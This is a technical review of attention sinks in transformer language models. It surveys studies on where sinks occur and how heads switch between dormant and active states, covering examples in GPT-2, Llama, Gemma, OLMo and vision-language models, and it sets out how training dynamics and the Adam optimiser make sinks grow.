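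Newlines were a lenient choice of replacement, though, because earlier studies cited by Gu and colleagues had found that full stops and newlines in the middle of a text can be sinks too. Random words would have been a harder test. Gu and colleagues later ran a version of this test, measuring attention on sequences of random tokens, and most heads in the models they tried still had a sink on the first token.

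Xiao and colleagues' explanation of the sink is similar to null retrieval. Their experiments fit it but don't show that the sink returns nothing. Deleting a sink also shrinks the softmax denominator, which scales up the weights on all the other tokens and does damage even if the sink's value is zero. If the value is a useful vector, the head loses that too. Perplexity should rise sharply in both cases. The newline test has the same limit, because newlines at the start restore both a key and a value. Separating the two cases would require keeping the sink's key and setting only its value to zero.

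### How many heads have a sink?

Gu and colleagues measured the percentage of heads with a sink on the first token for ordinary text, tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and one random token repeated 64 times. They used 64 tokens per sequence and the sink metric with a threshold of 0.3.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.00 | 70.29 | 62.28 |
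| Mistral-7B | 97.49 | 75.21 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA2-7B Base | 92.47 | 90.13 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA3-8B Base | 99.02 | 91.23 | 0.00 |

The results on random tokens confirm that a sink doesn't need a meaningful first word. They also give a rough test of null retrieval. A random sequence contains almost nothing worth retrieving, so if sinks collect attention from heads that find no match, they should be at least as common there as in ordinary text. They are less common in all four models, and much less common in Mistral-7B. This is only weak evidence against the simplest version of the null-retrieval reading, because random sequences are unlike anything in the training data and some heads may find accidental matches in them.

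The zeros in the last column have a different cause. Mistral and the LLaMA models encode position only by rotating queries and keys, so if every token is the same, every position starts with the same hidden state. Each head's value vectors in the first layer are then identical, and their weighted average is that same vector whatever the attention weights. Every position therefore gets the same attention output and the same MLP output, so the hidden states are still identical after the first layer and, by the same argument, after every later layer.

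The first token in these models normally develops massive activations, and here all 64 tokens do because their hidden states are identical. Attention then spreads over 64 equally good sinks, none of them reaches the threshold, and the metric falls to zero. If all the value vectors are as small as a sink's usually is, the heads would still output close to nothing. GPT-2 differs because it adds a learned position vector to each embedding, which distinguishes the first token from its copies.

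Gu and colleagues found sinks even in Pythia-14M, which has only 14 million parameters. Pythia was the only one of the five model families they compared in which larger models tended to have more sinks. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chat model, doesn't change sinks much. The metric went from 92.47% to 92.88% in LLaMA2-7B and from 99.02% to 98.85% in LLaMA3-8B. Mistral-7B had the largest change, from 97.49% to 88.34%.

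The evidence on whether the type of text matters is less consistent. Gu and colleagues found that it had a negligible effect across 17 domains of the Pile, a large collection of training text. Khalil, in *The Singular Anchor*, compared GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models on five categories of text and found that the first token's share was highest for short texts and lowest for code. Both results could be true, because Gu and colleagues fixed the length at 64 tokens and counted heads above a threshold, so a head whose attention to the first token falls from 0.8 to 0.5 would count as a sink both times. Khalil also found that the first token gets far more attention than the next few in all three families, which fits the perplexity results above, where three of the four models needed only one token.

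Most of these measurements are of models released between 2019 and 2024. Figures for larger and newer models often use other measures. Xiao's 2025 retrospective for MIT HAN Lab, *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, cites Barbero and colleagues, who found sinks in 80% of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B. This is lower than the 99.02% for LLaMA3-8B, but the two are comparable only if the threshold and text length match. Su and colleagues cite 98% for LLaMA and other models, but that is the share of heads where the first token receives more attention than any other token, which can happen with a weight well below 0.3.

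Sinks have also affected how developers design models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, have a learned number in each head's softmax that can take the place of a sink token.

### Sinks on other tokens

In language models with a causal mask, the first token can be a sink, and so can delimiters and other tokens with little meaning. In OLMo, for example, the full stop was a sink. Gu and colleagues note that these low-meaning tokens differ from model to model and have no fixed position. Without a causal mask, the first position has no special status, and the sink can be anywhere.

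One example is NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta that covers 200 languages. Its encoder reads the source sentence, and its decoder writes the translation using cross-attention. The queries come from the translation and the keys and values from the source, so every query can attend to the whole source sentence. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, recorded the cross-attention of the 600-million-parameter version while it translated 1,000 English sentences into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo.

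Between 78.1% and 86.6% of the attention went to special tokens, nearly all of it to the end-of-sequence marker. The words of the sentence got between 9.2% and 16.5%. The words' share was between 17% and 20% when the target language was German, Turkish, Chinese or Hindi.

Mutisya and Mugane also describe language tags (markers that identify the input language) and punctuation as sinks, but their measurements don't support this. The tags received 1.5% to 2.0% of the attention and punctuation 2.5% to 3.4%. The source sentences averaged about 22 tokens, so an even spread would give each token between 4% and 5%, which is more than the tag received. Later in the paper, they put the tag's share at 40% to 45%, which contradicts their table. They interpret the end marker as a no-op for steps where no source word is relevant, but they measured only attention weights, so the marker's value vector could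 still carry information.

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In 2023, Darcet and colleagues found that some patches in uninformative background areas had unusually large hidden states and attracted a lot of attention. MIT HAN Lab describes these patches as scratchpads that the model has repurposed for its computations. Darcet and colleagues proposed adding blank tokens, called registers, for that purpose. If the model stores intermediate results in a background patch, a head that attends to that patch is retrieving those results, so "null retrieval" would be the wrong description.

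### Borrowed sinks in vision-language models

A vision-language model uses a vision encoder to turn an image into tokens, then passes them to a language model together with the user's question. Zhang, Martin and colleagues studied ten such models in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), from four recent families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Pixtral and Gemma-4. They used questions about small details in large images, with the location of the relevant object marked. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the marked area and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention to the image were spread evenly over its tokens.

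In seven of the ten models, these tokens received about a quarter to four fifths of the attention to the image. The language model seems to matter more than the vision encoder. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same encoder but different language models, and the sinks received 2% of the attention to the image in the first and 24% in the second.

The language model also has a sink in the text. In the seven models without a sliding attention window, which include three with few image sinks, one text token received 40% to 65% of the attention from the question. Zhang and colleagues compared this token's key with the keys of the image tokens, after subtracting the average image key. In all seven models with image sinks, the image sinks' keys pointed towards the text sink's key, and this direction separated them almost perfectly from other image tokens. Earlier work had used the size of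 the hidden state to find sinks, but that method failed in some model families.

To test whether the key's direction causes the attention, researchers edited keys in four models. When they removed the text sink's direction from the image sinks' keys, those sinks' share of the attention to the image fell to zero, while removing a random direction left it unchanged. When they gave the text sink's key to eight random image tokens, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention to the image, compared with at most 9% when given a random key of the same length.

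Zhang and colleagues then moved the image sinks' keys to a typical value along that direction throughout each model. The attention went to the text sink, whose share rose by 10 to 21 percentage points, and the marked object gained none. Accuracy changed by at most three points, and the next-token prediction barely changed.

Llama 2's performance collapsed when it lost its first tokens, but these models performed almost as well without their image sinks. The text sink could still take the attention, so the weights on ordinary tokens did not have to grow. The two sinks are interchangeable, but this does not prove that either is empty, because the image sinks' values point in the same direction as the text sink's. Stronger evidence that the image sinks are nearly empty is that, at the layer where they were strongest, they held 29% to 77% of the attention to the image but supplied only 3% to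 16% of the length of the attention output.

Gemma-4 doesn't fit this pattern. In most of its layers, a token can attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, and the question is often too far from the text sink to attend to it. A few image tokens take 63% to 81% of the attention to the image in those layers. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image so that the whole prompt fitted in the window, a third to a half of the question's attention moved back to the text. The image tokens therefore substitute for the text sink when it is out of reach, and their keys also point towards its key. But their value vectors are ordinary in size and make up most of the output of those layers, so the heads still retrieve something from these tokens. Editing the tokens' keys also changed the model's predictions much more than in the other families.

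## When does a head go dormant, and what makes it active again?

A head goes dormant when the sink's logit is far above those of all other keys, and it becomes active when that margin disappears. This can happen because the text contains a key that matches the query better, or because the current token's query matches the sink less well. Researchers have traced this switch in a toy task and in a few heads from real models.

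### A toy task that needs a head only sometimes

Guo and colleagues designed the Bigram-Backcopy task so that an attention head would be useful at some positions and useless at others. The vocabulary has 64 characters, and every sequence starts with a BOS token. Most of the text comes from a Markov chain, in which the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from a small Shakespeare dataset. The three most frequent characters, "t", "e" and the space, act as triggers. The character after a trigger is a copy of the character before it.

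In the invented sequence BOS, h, o, t, o, the chain picks "o" after "h" and "t" after "o". Because "t" is a trigger, the next character has to be another "o". The chain then takes over again and might pick "r". An MLP can predict what follows "o" because that depends only on the current character. Predicting what follows "t" requires the character before "t", which only attention can supply.

Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer, one head and one MLP on sequences of 256 tokens until its predictions were nearly optimal. At triggers, the head attended to the preceding character. At other characters, it attended mostly to BOS, which had the smallest value vector in the sequence. In the invented sequence, the head at "t" would attend to the first "o", and the head at the second "o" would attend to BOS.

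A simplified version of the model, which they analyse mathematically, helps explain why the head should stay off at the second "o". The MLP writes the logarithm of the chain's probabilities $p_k$, which is already the right answer. The value of each ordinary character adds an amount $s$ to the score of that same character, and the value of BOS is zero. If the sink has logit $a$ and every other key has logit 0, the model's score for character $k$ after an ordinary character is

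$$\log p_k + \frac{s\,M_k}{e^{a} + n}$$

where $n$ is the number of characters so far and $M_k$ is how many of them were $k$. Suppose $s$ is 10. At the second "o", with $n = 4$, a sink logit of 7 reduces the head's contribution to 0.02 for "o" and 0.01 for "h", which barely changes the prediction. With a sink logit of 0, the head would add 4 to the score of "o" and 2 to that of "h". That would make "o" about 55 times as likely, and "h" about 7 times as likely, compared with a character that hasn't appeared yet.

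At "t", the MLP in the simplified model writes nothing. If the key of the preceding "o" has a logit of 7 and the other keys have logits of 0, that "o" gets 99.7% of the attention, and the model predicts "o" with the same probability. Guo and colleagues prove that the simplified model's predictions converge to the true probabilities if the logits and values grow in the right way.

In the trained head, however, ordinary characters attend to something other than BOS on some sequences, and triggers sometimes serve as sinks. The triggers' value vectors are also close to zero, probably because the head doesn't need to copy them, since the character before a trigger is always an ordinary one unless the trigger opens the sequence.

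Guo and colleagues then set each component's output to zero. Without the MLP, predictions after ordinary characters fell to nearly the level of random guessing, while predictions after triggers got worse but remained much better than random. Without the head, predictions after ordinary characters did not change, but those after triggers became worse than random guessing. The trained MLP must therefore write something misleading at triggers, which the head normally overrides.

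Null retrieval predicts this pattern. But the task has only two parts, and the MLP can handle one of them alone. Language models have hundreds of heads with overlapping functions, so their heads and MLPs may not divide the work in the same way.

### The active-dormant claim

Guo and colleagues generalise from the toy task to pretrained models, whose heads they say are "often governed by the active-dormant mechanism". The claim describes two phases:

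1. In the dormant phase, on non-trigger tokens, the head gives most of its weight to the BOS token. It adds very little to the residual stream and has little effect on the model's output.
2. In the active phase, on trigger tokens, the head gives most of its weight to relevant tokens in the context. It adds a lot to the residual stream and has a large effect on the model's output.

They also propose a condition for dormancy. The model must be able to predict the next token accurately without the head, and adding the value of any earlier token, apart from a few special ones, must make the prediction worse. The second part matters because a head that only repeated what the MLP had written might do no harm, and training would then do little to move its attention to a sink. At the second "o" in the example, the MLP has already supplied the right probabilities, and the values of the earlier letters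 would distort them.

The head must also be useful elsewhere. If it were never useful, training could shrink all its value vectors, and it would output nothing wherever it attended. In the toy task, the ordinary characters need large value vectors because the head has to copy those characters after triggers.

### A head that is active on code

The paper's main example from a real model is head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. (One sentence of the paper misprints it as head 26.) The head is dormant on Wikipedia prose, where its attention concentrates on the sink, and active on code from GitHub, where it attends to various tokens.

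To test whether the head matters, Guo and colleagues set its value vectors to zero. The model's loss rose substantially on GitHub code and hardly at all on Wikipedia text.

But the comparison covers whole sequences, so it doesn't identify what in the code activates the head. The trigger could be a particular kind of token, such as a bracket or an indent, or the head could respond to any token once earlier layers have marked the text as code. The head may also be dormant at many positions within a program.

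Guo and colleagues chose this head because the condition that makes it active is easy to state. Head 28 in the same layer shows roughly the opposite pattern and is more active on Wikipedia than on GitHub. Head 20 is also dormant on some inputs and active on others, but the researchers saw no difference in its activity between the two sources and call its behaviour harder to interpret.

### The apostrophe head

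A head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google, has an especially clear trigger. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to BOS. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) first studied this head in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) returned to it in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* as an example of how sinks work, and compared its behavior to an "if-else" statement.

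Barbero and colleagues found that BOS had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head writes almost nothing when it attends to BOS, its default, and a lot when it attends to an apostrophe.

The head is in the first layer, so no earlier layer has moved information between tokens, and the query at each position depends only on the token there and its position. The query therefore can't encode that the previous token is an apostrophe. That information reaches the head only through the apostrophe's key. Attention moves away from BOS because that key matches the query better.

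The head must also ignore apostrophes further back. It can do this because Gemma, like Llama, rotates queries and keys. The rotation treats the vectors as a series of two-entry pairs and turns each pair at a different speed, up to 1 radian per token. Suppose that in the fastest pair the query is lined up so that it matches a key exactly one token back. The pair then contributes

$$A\cos(d)$$

to the logit, where $A$ is the product of the two lengths and $d$ is the distance in tokens from that preferred position. One token further back, the contribution drops to 0.54$A$, but six tokens further back it rises to 0.96$A$. A head that relies on this pair alone would need a very large $A$ to separate the two positions, and combining several pairs makes this easier.

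Barbero and colleagues proved that for any query and any distance, there is a key that gives the highest attention weight at that distance. They also found a head in Gemma's first layer that always attends to the previous token, whatever that token is. The apostrophe head needs a similar preference for the previous position, and a key that stands out only for apostrophes.

Barbero and colleagues (2025) call the apostrophe head a real-world example of the Bigram-Backcopy task, but the resemblance is only partial. In the toy task, the current character is the trigger and the head copies whatever comes before it, whereas in Gemma the trigger is the previous token itself. Ran-Milo likewise compares the apostrophe head to a lookup of one particular earlier token.

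The dormant and active modes may also be less distinct in very long texts. Barbero and colleagues expect the pattern to hold only for inputs like those in training, because softmax attention spreads out as the context grows.

### What sets the sink's logit

In these examples, each query gives the sink a high logit unless something changes it. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced where this default comes from in the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector, called a bias, to every query and every key. With biases $b_Q$ and $b_K$, the logit before scaling is

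$$q_i\cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) + (W_Q x_i)\cdot b_K + b_Q\cdot(W_K x_j) + b_Q\cdot b_K$$

The terms that contain $b_K$ are the same for every position $j$ the head could attend to, so they cancel in the softmax. The remaining terms are a match between the two tokens, $(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)$, and a shift, $b_Q\cdot(W_K x_j)$, that depends only on the token receiving the attention.

Ran-Milo and colleagues found that in layers 4 to 11 this shift was much larger for the first position than for the others. Every query therefore has the same built-in pull towards the first token, which acts as a fixed cutoff for the other keys.

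They tested this on 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, split equally among ordinary sentences, maths problems and code. On average, tokens in the second half of each input gave the first token 56.3% of their attention. Setting the query bias to zero in every layer reduced this to 25.1%. An even spread would give about 3.4%, so some of the remaining attention must come from the match between the tokens, which can differ from query to query.

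The shift is large because the query bias lines up with the first token's massive activations. Zeroing the three columns of the key matrix that read those activations reduced the first token's share of attention to 36.7%, while zeroing three random columns left it at 56.3%. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that many models develop sinks without a query bias, so those models must produce the default differently.

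Guo and colleagues examined head 31 in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B on the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." Every token's query was nearly at right angles to every key except the BOS key, so BOS was the only match. The BOS value vector was already close to zero. This head runs before the first MLP, so its sink doesn't depend on massive activations, which the MLPs of the first two layers produce in this model.

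If a sink is a fixed cutoff, its logit should be nearly the same for different queries. Guo and colleagues checked this in OLMo by adding 128 random tokens, one at a time, to the end of the same text. In layer 24, the added tokens' logits for the first token and the full stop, both sinks, varied much less than their logits for other tokens.

This fits a fixed cutoff but doesn't rule out a switch in the query. In the simplified model of the toy task, the sink's logit is 0 for the three triggers and can be equally high for all 61 ordinary characters. If a head in OLMo also had only a few trigger tokens, a random sample of 128 tokens might contain none of them, and the sink's logits would look constant.

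### Neurons that turn heads down

The query can also change the sink's logit directly. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) identifies MLP neurons that appear to do this and calls them attention deactivation neurons.

When a neuron in an MLP is active, it adds a fixed vector $w$, scaled by its activation, to the current token's residual stream. A head in a later layer reads that stream through its query matrix. If we ignore normalisation, each unit of the neuron's output changes the BOS token's logit by

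$$h = (W_Q\, w)\cdot k_{\text{BOS}}$$

A positive $h$ means that the neuron raises the sink's logit and turns the head down. A negative $h$ means the opposite.

Gurnee and colleagues first checked that attending to BOS would silence a head. In GPT-2 medium, for the median head, the vector that BOS adds to the residual stream was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. They then computed $h$ for every neuron-head pair and tested the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 for head 0 of layer 5. They deleted this neuron's contribution only from what the head read at the current token. When the neuron had been active, the deletion reduced the head's attention to BOS and made the head's output larger.

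This is better evidence of causation than a correlation between the neuron's activity and the head's attention would be, because the deletion affects only the path between them. They give five more examples of neurons that turn heads down or up. The test measures the neuron's effect on the head's attention and output, but not whether turning the head down improves the model's predictions. They also picked pairs with high scores, so it's unclear how many heads have such a neuron.

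The more the sink's logit rises, the more the head's output from the other tokens shrinks, without changing direction. If the sink has half the weight, for example, raising its logit by 4.6 gives it 99% and cuts the other tokens' contribution by a factor of 50. Neurons like this could therefore control how strongly a head writes, as well as whether it writes at all.

### Failed searches and unneeded heads

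Of the heads that researchers have examined closely, some attend to the sink after a failed search, and others do so because their function doesn't apply to the current token. For two of the heads, the reason is unclear.

| Head | When it attends to the sink | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Apostrophe head, Gemma 7B | The previous token is not an apostrophe | Failed search |
| Bigram-Backcopy head | The current character is not a trigger | Not needed |
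| Verb-object head, BERT | The current word is not a noun | Not needed |
| Layer 16 head 25, Llama 2 7B | The text is prose, not code | Unclear |
| Layer 5 head 0, GPT-2 medium | More when a certain neuron is active | Unclear |

The apostrophe head is the best match for null retrieval. It also fits the prediction that attention should move from the sink to a relevant key when one appears. Barbero and colleagues show attention weights but not logits, so we can't check whether the switch happens when the apostrophe's logit exceeds BOS's.

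The Bigram-Backcopy head always has a previous character it could copy. It attends to the sink after ordinary characters because the MLP already predicts the next one, and a copy would make the prediction worse. The BERT head that Clark and colleagues studied is similar, because a word that is not a noun is not the object of any verb. In these cases, the head's query matches the sink instead of describing information to retrieve. The sink still lets the head output nothing, but "no relevant key" is a misleading explanation of why the head is dormant.

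The distinction is harder to draw in deeper layers, because a query there can contain the results of earlier lookups. By layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, the current token's hidden state may already record that the text is prose. Head 25 could then be off because that information changed its query, or because its query is unchanged and prose contains no matching key. Similarly, the neuron in GPT-2 medium acts through the query, but it might be active because earlier layers found nothing relevant in the text.

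Zeroing a head's output can't distinguish these explanations because it leaves the queries and keys unchanged. A better test would combine queries from one text with keys from another. If head 25 attended to GitHub code using queries computed on Wikipedia, the Wikipedia text must have lacked a matching key. If it still attended to the sink, the query was probably switching it off.

This evidence comes from very few heads. Guo and colleagues describe three of the 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B, although they say many others depend on context in a similar way. Researchers also tend to pick heads that are easy to explain, so heads with a clear trigger, such as the apostrophe head, are probably overrepresented. Head 20, which is sometimes active and sometimes dormant for no obvious reason, may be more typical.

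## When do sinks appear during pretraining, and what makes them grow?

In the small models that Gu and colleagues trained, sinks appeared after one or two thousand training steps and then spread to more heads. Guo and colleagues explain the growth as a feedback loop in which a sink with a harmless value attracts more attention, and the extra attention keeps the value harmless. They prove each half of the loop separately for a simplified version of their toy model. Checkpoints from a 7-billion-parameter language model show a similar pattern.

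### Sweeps on small models

Gu and colleagues pretrained a series of small Llama-style models, changing one setting at a time. The default model has 10 layers of 8 heads and about 60 million parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. It trains for 20,000 steps on 5 billion tokens from the Pile, with a million tokens per batch, so it goes through the data about four times. In this run, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and by the end 18.18% of heads had one.

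The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, had a large effect. A smaller rate delayed the sinks and left fewer of them. To check whether slower learning alone explained this, Gu and colleagues trained the models with smaller rates for proportionally more steps. The validation loss in the table is the average loss on text the model wasn't trained on, so lower is better.

| Learning rate | Steps | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
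|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 10,000 | 23.44% | 3.79 |
| 0.0004 | 20,000 | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 0.0002 | 40,000 | 16.81% | 3.68 |
| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 6.29% | 3.67 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that sinks emerge once a model has trained effectively. But the model with the fewest sinks also had the lowest loss, so a model of this size can predict text well without many of them.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, had a less regular effect.

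| Weight decay | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.20% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 (default) | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.08% | 3.80 |
| 1.0 | 37.71% | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 6.13% | 4.23 |
| 5.0 | 0.01% | 5.24 |

Sinks form without weight decay, so decay can't be their cause. Moderate decay more than doubles their number while making the model slightly worse. A weight decay of 5.0 removes up to 0.2% of every weight per step, and the model barely learns.

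Batch size had almost no effect on the share of heads with a sink. The share stayed between 16.19% and 18.18% for batches of 250,000 to 2 million tokens, although the loss fell from 3.92 to 3.68. Every run had 20,000 steps, so the model with the largest batches processed eight times as many tokens as the one with the smallest and did not develop more sinks. The number and size of the updates seem to matter more than the amount of text in each one.

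The variety of the training text matters. When Gu and colleagues cut the training data from 5 billion tokens to 100 million or 50 million, keeping the batch size and number of steps the same, the sinks disappeared and the metric stayed below 1% throughout training. These models also overfitted, meaning they memorised their training text and became worse at predicting new text.

Gu and colleagues argue that the shortage of data, not overfitting, prevented the sinks. Their evidence doesn't separate the two very well, because overfitting began between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when sinks appeared in the default run. By step 1,000, the model trained on 50 million tokens had already gone through its data 20 times.

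### Sinks in a larger model

Models with a billion parameters can take much longer to develop their sinks. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on 20 billion tokens, the amount a widely used rule recommends for its size. At that point, 36.33% of heads had a sink on the first token when the training text included a BOS token, compared with 10.34% when it didn't. After 100 billion tokens, 76.58% had one with BOS and 79.89% without, so the BOS token made sinks form sooner but didn't lead to more of them in the end.

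Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model must predict at the first position. If the first token is always BOS, the right prediction there is always the same distribution, which gives how often each token opens a text. Without BOS, the model must predict the second token from the first, a harder task whose answer varies with the input. They split the gradient at the first position (the direction in which training pushes the weights) into one part that builds the sink and another that improves the prediction. They argue that the second part interferes with the first, and does so for longer without BOS.

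If that were right, dropping the prediction at BOS from the training loss should produce more sinks. Peng and colleagues tried this at three learning rates:

| Learning rate | Heads with a sink, normal loss | Without the prediction at BOS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 54.11% | 50.56% |
| 0.0004 | 67.97% | 54.92% |
| 0.0005 | 33.24% | 57.31% |

The number of sinks rose at only one of the three learning rates, so the interference explanation has weak support. In the normal models, the highest learning rate produced the fewest sinks, which doesn't match the trend in Gu and colleagues' sweep.

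As in the smaller models, more sinks don't reliably mean a better model. Peng and colleagues report that a higher share of sinks consistently went with better downstream scores, but dropping the prediction at BOS improved the average score at all three rates, including the two at which sinks became rarer.

### How a sink and its value reinforce each other

Guo and colleagues analysed the growth of sinks in the simplified model of the Bigram-Backcopy task, looking only at ordinary characters, where the head should leave the MLP's prediction unchanged. The sink's logit $a$, the number of characters so far $n$ and the number of copies $M_k$ are as before. But the sink's value can now add an amount $u_k$ to the score of character $k$, and each earlier copy of $k$ adds its own amount $s_k$. The model's score for $k$ is then

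$$\log p_k + \frac{e^{a}u_k + s_k M_k}{e^{a}+n}$$

The loop has two halves.

1. **A harmless value raises the sink's logit.** Suppose $u_k$ is the same for every character. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so attending to the sink costs nothing. The head's only effect comes from the other characters, whose contributions distort the prediction by $s_kM_k/(e^a+n)$. For small distortions, the extra loss is about
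$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_kM_k)}{2(e^a+n)^2}$$
where the variance is over the next character, drawn with probabilities $p_k$. Raising $a$ reduces this loss, so training raises $a$. Once $e^a$ is much larger than $n$, the slope of the loss is proportional to $e^{-2a}$, which gives
$$\frac{da}{dt}\propto e^{-2a}\quad\Rightarrow\quad a\approx\tfrac12\ln t+\text{constant}$$
The sink's logit keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Training for ten times as long adds only 1.15 to it.

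2. **A high logit makes the sink's value harmless.** Now suppose that $a$ is large and fixed. The sink has nearly all the weight, so any differences among the $u_k$ go almost directly into the prediction, and training removes them. Each $u_k$ converges to the average of the starting values, plus a correction that shrinks as $e^{-a}$. The average itself can't move, because the loss responds only to differences between scores. If the 64 starting values are random and centred on zero, the vector ends up about $\sqrt{64}=8$ times shorter.

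Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement. They expect it to end in a stable phase where every ordinary character gives the sink nearly the same high logit and the sink's value is small.

In this model, though, a harmless value doesn't have to be small. The first half of the proof works for any constant $u_k$, however large, and the second half shows only that the value becomes constant. In one simulation of the simplified model, the BOS token's value settled at a clearly nonzero constant. It went to zero only when Guo and colleagues also trained an extra matrix that multiplies the value. A real head's output passes through many later layers, and a constant vector might not be harmless to them.

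### What the theorem assumes

The theorem describes a late stage of training, when the model has already learned most of the task. It assumes that the MLP predicts perfectly after ordinary characters and that the head has the right attention pattern at triggers. Only the sink's logits and value can change, and the other characters' values are fixed and nonnegative. The theorem leaves out the loss at triggers. It also requires that the products $s_kM_k$ are not all equal, since otherwise the head's output would be constant and there would be nothing to suppress.

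The proof of each half of the loop also holds the other variable fixed. The first shows that the logit grows if the value is already constant, and the second that the value flattens if the logit is already the same for every ordinary character. Neither proves that a model starting from random weights will enter the loop, so the evidence for that comes from training runs.

In the full one-layer model, which learned the task from scratch, the loss on both parts of the task came close to its minimum within 1,000 steps. Attention to BOS began to rise as the head learned to copy, so the head acquired its function before it needed a way to switch off. The sink's logit kept growing and its value kept shrinking long after the predictions had stopped improving noticeably. The logit rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the step number from step 1,000 to step 10,000, then sped up, and levelled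 off at around step 100,000.

The speed-up may come from the optimiser. The theorem assumes that the weights move in proportion to the gradient, but the model was trained with Adam. Adam largely compensates for shrinking gradients, so the logit could grow faster than the theorem predicts.

### Solutions without a sink

The theorem's third part describes where the loop can come to rest, and it includes solutions with no sink at all. The loss is at its minimum whenever every ordinary character gives the sink the same logit $a$ and the sink's value satisfies

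$$u_k = c - e^{-a}s_kM_k$$

for some constant $c$. Any value of $a$ will do, because the sink's value then exactly cancels the contributions of the other characters.

In the earlier sequence BOS, h, o, t, o, a BOS logit of 0 let the head add 4 to the score of "o" and 2 to that of "h". If the BOS token's value is −20 for "o" and −10 for "h", then with a fifth of the attention it contributes −4 and −2, which cancels these additions and makes the prediction perfect. In this solution, BOS gets no more attention than any other token and has the longest value vector, the opposite of a sink with a drained value.

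Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem seems to allow a stable model without sinks, and note that trained models end up with fairly large logits in practice, but they don't explain why. The discrepancy probably comes from another of the theorem's assumptions, that the counts $M_k$ are the same at every position in every text.

The cancelling solution depends on this assumption. BOS can attend only to itself, so its value is the same in every text, but the counts vary. In the sequence BOS, o, h, t, h, the value that worked before leaves +2 on "h" and −2 on "o", which makes "h" about 55 times as likely relative to "o" as it should be.

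More generally, if two texts of the same length have different counts, the sink's value can cancel the other characters in one of them but not in both. The remaining error is proportional to $1/(e^a+n)$, so raising the sink's logit $a$ shrinks it for any text. Once the counts vary, the solutions without a sink are therefore no longer optimal, and the loss approaches its minimum only as $a$ goes to infinity.

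This argument applies to a single head and a sink with a fixed value. A model with several heads could cancel one head's output with another's, as in the two-head solution to Ran-Milo's task.

### Checkpoints from OLMo

Guo and colleagues examined published training checkpoints of OLMo-7B to find out whether a real language model develops in the same way. They used one checkpoint every 500 steps up to step 10,000, then one at step 25,000 and one every 50,000 steps from 50,000 to nearly the end, at 449,000. Most of their measurements are from layer 24 on the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", where the first token and the full stop both act as sinks.

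The share of attention on these two tokens, averaged over heads, rose quickly at the start of training and then stayed between 0.9 and 1. If each word is one token, uniform attention would give them a combined share of about 0.45 in such a short text. The value vectors of all tokens shrank at first, but those of the two sinks shrank much further, mainly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Over the same period, the gap between the sinks' logits and those of the other tokens grew roughly logarithmically with the step number. However, Guo and colleagues consider the evidence for logarithmic growth in language models inconclusive.

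They repeated the analysis on 128 Wikipedia excerpts of 8 tokens each, treating the two most attended tokens in each head as its sinks. Nearly every head developed a sink early in training, almost always on the first token. The logits that different tokens gave the first token rose until the sink formed, then settled at similar levels, as expected in the stable phase. Only the first token's value became much smaller than the rest. The second most attended token had a value of ordinary size, so a large share of attention doesn't always lead to a drained value.

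Attention to the sinks was already high when most of the decline in their values occurred. This order fits the second half of the loop, in which attention drives the value down. It gives less support to the first half, in which a harmless value attracts attention, although a value may become harmless enough to attract attention well before it reaches its final size.

The checkpoints show only that the two trends occur together. A stronger test would be to train a model with the sink's value vector held at an ordinary length and see whether attention still accumulates on the sink.

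### Why Adam produces massive activations

The first token's hidden state in OLMo grew linearly throughout training, while those of other tokens levelled off. Guo and colleagues found the same growth in their toy task once the model had three layers, and traced it to the optimiser.

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also divides by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size. So under Adam, a weight with a tiny gradient that always has the same sign moves about as fast as one with a large gradient.

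In the three-layer models, the BOS token's hidden state after the first layer grew steadily with Adam and stayed at a normal size with SGD. Both versions developed sinks. Guo and colleagues propose an explanation based on normalisation. They write the BOS token's hidden state as $m\eta+\varepsilon$, where $\eta$ is the direction that a later head's key matrix looks for, $\varepsilon$ is everything else, both have length 1, and their dot product is $\rho$. After normalisation, the sink's logit is

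$$a=\tilde a\,\frac{m+\rho}{\sqrt{m^2+2m\rho+1}}$$

where $\tilde a$ is the largest logit the head can produce with its current weights. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.1. The logit is 74% of $\tilde a$ when $m=1$, 99.5% when $m=10$ and 99.995% when $m=100$. Making $m$ larger always helps, but soon by almost nothing, because the slope falls as $1/m^3$.

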